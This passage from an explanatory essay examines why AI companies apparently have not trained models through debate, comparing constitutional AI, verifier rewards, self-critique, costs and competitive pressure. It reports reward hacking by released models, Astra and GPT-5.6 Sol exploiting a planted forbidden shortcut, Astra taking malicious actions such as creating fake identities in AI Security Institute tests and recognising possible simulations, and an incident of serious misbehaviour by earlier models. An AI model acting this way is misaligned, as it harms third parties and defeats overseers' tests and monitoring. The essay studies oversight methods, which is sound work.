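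They gave two reasons. They could use the theory of debate to study some problems before superhuman models existed, and language models had become good enough for experiments. They preferred debate to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's flawed labels, because they were more hopeful about improving the feedback than about controlling what a model learns from bad feedback.

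Irving had left DeepMind a year earlier, but debate still had support there. Brown-Cohen and Kenton were among the paper's core contributors, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was also an author. But the paper called its approach a research agenda. It expressed hope that successful tests on real tasks, such as debates about complex code with human experts as judges, could lead to wide adoption of amplified oversight "within the next few years". Its contributors evidently thought in April 2025 that this was still to come.

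#### Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known method for getting rewards from AI is constitutional AI. As Shah and colleagues describe it, a model criticises and revises answers using a set of written rules, and Anthropic uses the results in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The method has no opposing debater.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company had mostly fixed this by changing its app's instructions to the model, and was working on a fix in the training of later models. Outsiders can learn from this what Anthropic wants training to change, but not what will supply the reward. The company's published work on debate is still the 2023 research with a version of Claude 2.

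#### A fuller disclosure

The Chinese company StepFun disclosed more about its model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). It used programs to check logic, code and instruction following, and models to check answers in science and mathematics. Where no such check was possible, a reward model compared each response with a fixed reference response. For long reports, an AI judge marked each criterion on a list as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

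None of these rewards comes from a debate. StepFun is only one company, so its methods are little evidence of what other companies do, but they show how a developer can train a capable model on both kinds of task without a debate opponent.

### How much silence tells us

When companies rarely describe their training rewards, the absence of public evidence is only a weak reason to think they did not use debate. Suppose there was a 10% chance that a company used debate, and that it would disclose this half the time if it had. If the company discloses nothing, the chance that it used debate falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. If it would disclose debate only one time in ten, the chance falls only to 0.09/0.99, or about 9%.

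The evidence about Google DeepMind is somewhat better. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously shown that debate training reduces reward hacking and raises peak accuracy in highly capable models on problems they hadn't already mastered. They also wrote that even RLAIF only "has the potential to become a dominant paradigm". These claims would be odd if the company had already used debate to train released Gemini models. But employees can't always mention confidential work, and the study doesn't cover models trained since.

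The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. When OpenAI discussed why Astra had become better at controlling its written reasoning, it said it was fairly confident that its grading had put no significant direct pressure on that reasoning. So OpenAI discloses details of its grading when they bear on a safety result. If debate had improved Astra's behaviour, OpenAI would have had a reason to say so, though it might still have kept the method secret from competitors.

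### Rewards from a model's own criticism

Irving believes that companies have been using something related to debate since o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. He told 80,000 Hours he thought that, besides training these models on tasks with checkable answers, the companies showed a model the result of a task and asked it to judge that result, which he called training against "self-critique". He said he wasn't certain, because he wasn't working at any of the companies during that period.

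His belief fits the public documents. Google wrote that it used model-based rewards and had the model help with post-training, and StepFun described similar methods in more detail. But neither description confirms that OpenAI did the same with o1.

Like debate, self-critique relies on a model to find faults that a supervisor might miss. Shah and colleagues give the example of a few bad lines in a contract several thousand pages long.

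A critic might object to a harmless contract clause by misquoting a definition from 800 pages earlier. In a debate with a reply, the contract's author can point to the correct definition and has an incentive to do so. With self-critique, the judge may hear only the critic, or the critic and the judge may be the same model. Shah and colleagues present debate as the natural next step after critiques, because people may also need help assessing the critiques.

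The bigger difference is that self-critique has no opponent trained against the author. If the author learns a new way to hide mistakes, the critic isn't trained to catch up, whereas Bob would be in a debate. A company can replace the critic with a newer model, but that model won't necessarily have learned to catch this particular author's mistakes. OpenAI's CriticGPT had the same limitation.

Irving used the game of Go to explain the danger. A program trained only to beat one opponent of fixed strength learns moves that exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses badly to a stronger player. As an amateur, Irving himself got worse when he played too many games against much weaker players, because he got used to moves that worked only against them. He expects self-critique to work for a while on tasks without clear answers and then break down.

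So even if Irving is right about o1 and its successors, their training wouldn't count as debate as the 2018 proposal defined it. Companies may have been using debate in production for about two years by his looser 2022 definition, which only requires models to critique themselves.

### Why companies may not have adopted debate

The people involved have suggested several explanations for why companies don't train their models through debate. None of these explanations describes a decision made inside a company, so the best available test is whether they fit the dates and what companies have done in similar cases.

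#### Cheaper feedback worked well enough

A program that checks answers is very hard for other scoring methods to match. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that such a program gives the same score every time, almost instantly and at almost no cost, without running a second model. The guide recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible.

Irving thinks companies then expanded from checkable tasks to less clear-cut ones. They learned from how customers used their models, then bought or generated training data for whatever the models did badly. He doesn't think this requires a great breakthrough, and he expects models' abilities on less clear-cut tasks to lag behind their abilities on checkable ones by less than a few years.

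The dates support this explanation for the early years. OpenAI had made RLHF-trained models the default for its paying developers by early 2022, when people could still judge most answers. Shah and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that models had only recently begun producing answers that non-experts, and sometimes even experts, found hard to understand. Before then, companies rarely needed debate to help people judge a model's answers.

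It fits the later years less well. Irving pointed out that companies had tried very hard to get rid of reward hacking, but that their released models still did it. Astra is a mixed case. OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, 73 times. It also gave the models extremely hard cybersecurity problems and planted a forbidden shortcut. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

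In simulated cybersecurity tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, including creating fake identities and trying to get harmful code accepted into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took malicious actions in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the tests might be simulations, so these figures may not predict its behaviour in real situations.

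OpenAI made a lot of progress without any known use of debate. Serious problems remained, and nobody has shown that debate would have fixed them.

#### Debate costs more and is harder to run

In DeepMind's experiments, the judge voted eight times on each solution. If a model writes eight solutions to a problem, that takes 64 votes. In a debate, each solution also needs a critique, and the critic has to be trained too. For that, the developers run a second problem in which the model writes eight critiques of one solution, which takes another 64 votes. Training the model on the same number of solutions therefore takes 128 votes and 16 critiques with debate, none of which would be needed if a program could check the answers.

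Shah and colleagues had expected debate training to be difficult. Models have to learn to make, understand and answer arguments in a game with an enormous number of possible strategies, and the judge has to compare opposing arguments instead of rating a single response. Suitable tasks are also hard to find, because RLHF already works well on easy tasks, and on tasks that are too hard the debaters perform too poorly for training to get started.

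But companies do adopt expensive safety measures. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". It also trains its models against GPT-Red, so it accepts the complications of adversarial training.

In both cases OpenAI can measure what it gets for its money by counting the attacks that Astra resists and the misbehaviour that the monitor catches. A company that used debate on tasks without known answers would have no such count. It would have to rely on tests with other tasks, such as mathematics, and assume that the benefit carried over. This makes cost a more convincing explanation, since a company may be willing to spend heavily only when it can measure the benefit.

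#### Companies prefer experiments to theory

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the companies do hardly any theory. He thinks they learned to trust experiments from decades of progress in machine learning, and that continued success makes it hard for them to try anything else. He said they used to be somewhat dismissive of theory, and now say they want to do it but still don't. Resolution's founders, who include Irving, also complain that most of the companies' safety research is purely empirical.

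A preference for experiments over theory can't by itself explain why companies would avoid debate, because they can test debate by experiment. DeepMind was also interested in the theory. Its researchers published theorems about debate in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and Shah and colleagues chose debate partly because of its "compelling theoretical properties". They planned to do both theoretical work and experiments.

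Shah and colleagues were more worried about time, because they thought very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They mostly looked for safety measures that developers could quickly add to their existing training, and noted that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time. Debate is harder to add than a better reward model, because developers also have to train a critic and keep the game balanced.

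The experiments also gave companies little reason to adopt debate quickly. In October 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*, a paper on combining human and AI judgement, reported mixed results similar to those of DeepMind's 2024 study. DeepMind published more encouraging training results ten months later. A company that relied on experimental evidence when planning a 2025 model release could reasonably have decided to wait.

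This seems a better explanation than a general dislike of theory, but a company that strongly expected debate to be useful could have tested it on a large scale much sooner. Companies can run experiments without publishing them, and Anthropic had already described debate as promising in a small 2023 study.

#### Competition makes slow methods hard to choose

Irving thinks the methods that make AI systems safe may be slower and more expensive than those that don't. If companies are racing each other, any company that chooses the slower method falls behind. He thinks even a little pressure from governments to coordinate could be enough to get companies to choose the safer methods.

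OpenAI's first move away from debate came too early for competition to explain it. By April 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate and Christiano had left OpenAI, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off the current commercial race. Competition is a more plausible explanation for the years since then.

OpenAI also recently chose to pause some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after earlier OpenAI models seriously misbehaved in an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer. So competition doesn't rule out every delay, but OpenAI made this one in response to a visible failure, and it was short compared with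 what a much slower training method might require.

Irving suggested that a pause of at least a few months, just before companies train a very dangerous model, could allow time for alignment methods that are 2 to 10 times slower. He was talking about alignment methods in general, not debate specifically.

If a training run normally takes 30 days and the company has no extra computing power, the slower methods would need the following amounts of time:

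| Slowdown | Length of run | Extra time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 45 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 60 days | 30 days |
| 4 times | 120 days | 90 days |
| 10 times | 300 days | 270 days |

A two-week pause would therefore be enough if the method made training take slightly less than 1.5 times as long, and a three-month pause would be enough if it took 4 times as long. If it took 10 times as long, the company would need a pause of about nine months, unless it used the method for only part of the training or moved computing power from other projects. Irving also suggested shifting resources from capabilities to safety during a pause, which would shorten the pause needed.

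He thought agreement among fewer than ten people, including the heads of the AI companies and a few national leaders, might be enough for a slowdown. The companies would still have to decide which slower method to use, and on tasks without known answers, they could not directly measure whether debate made their models more honest.
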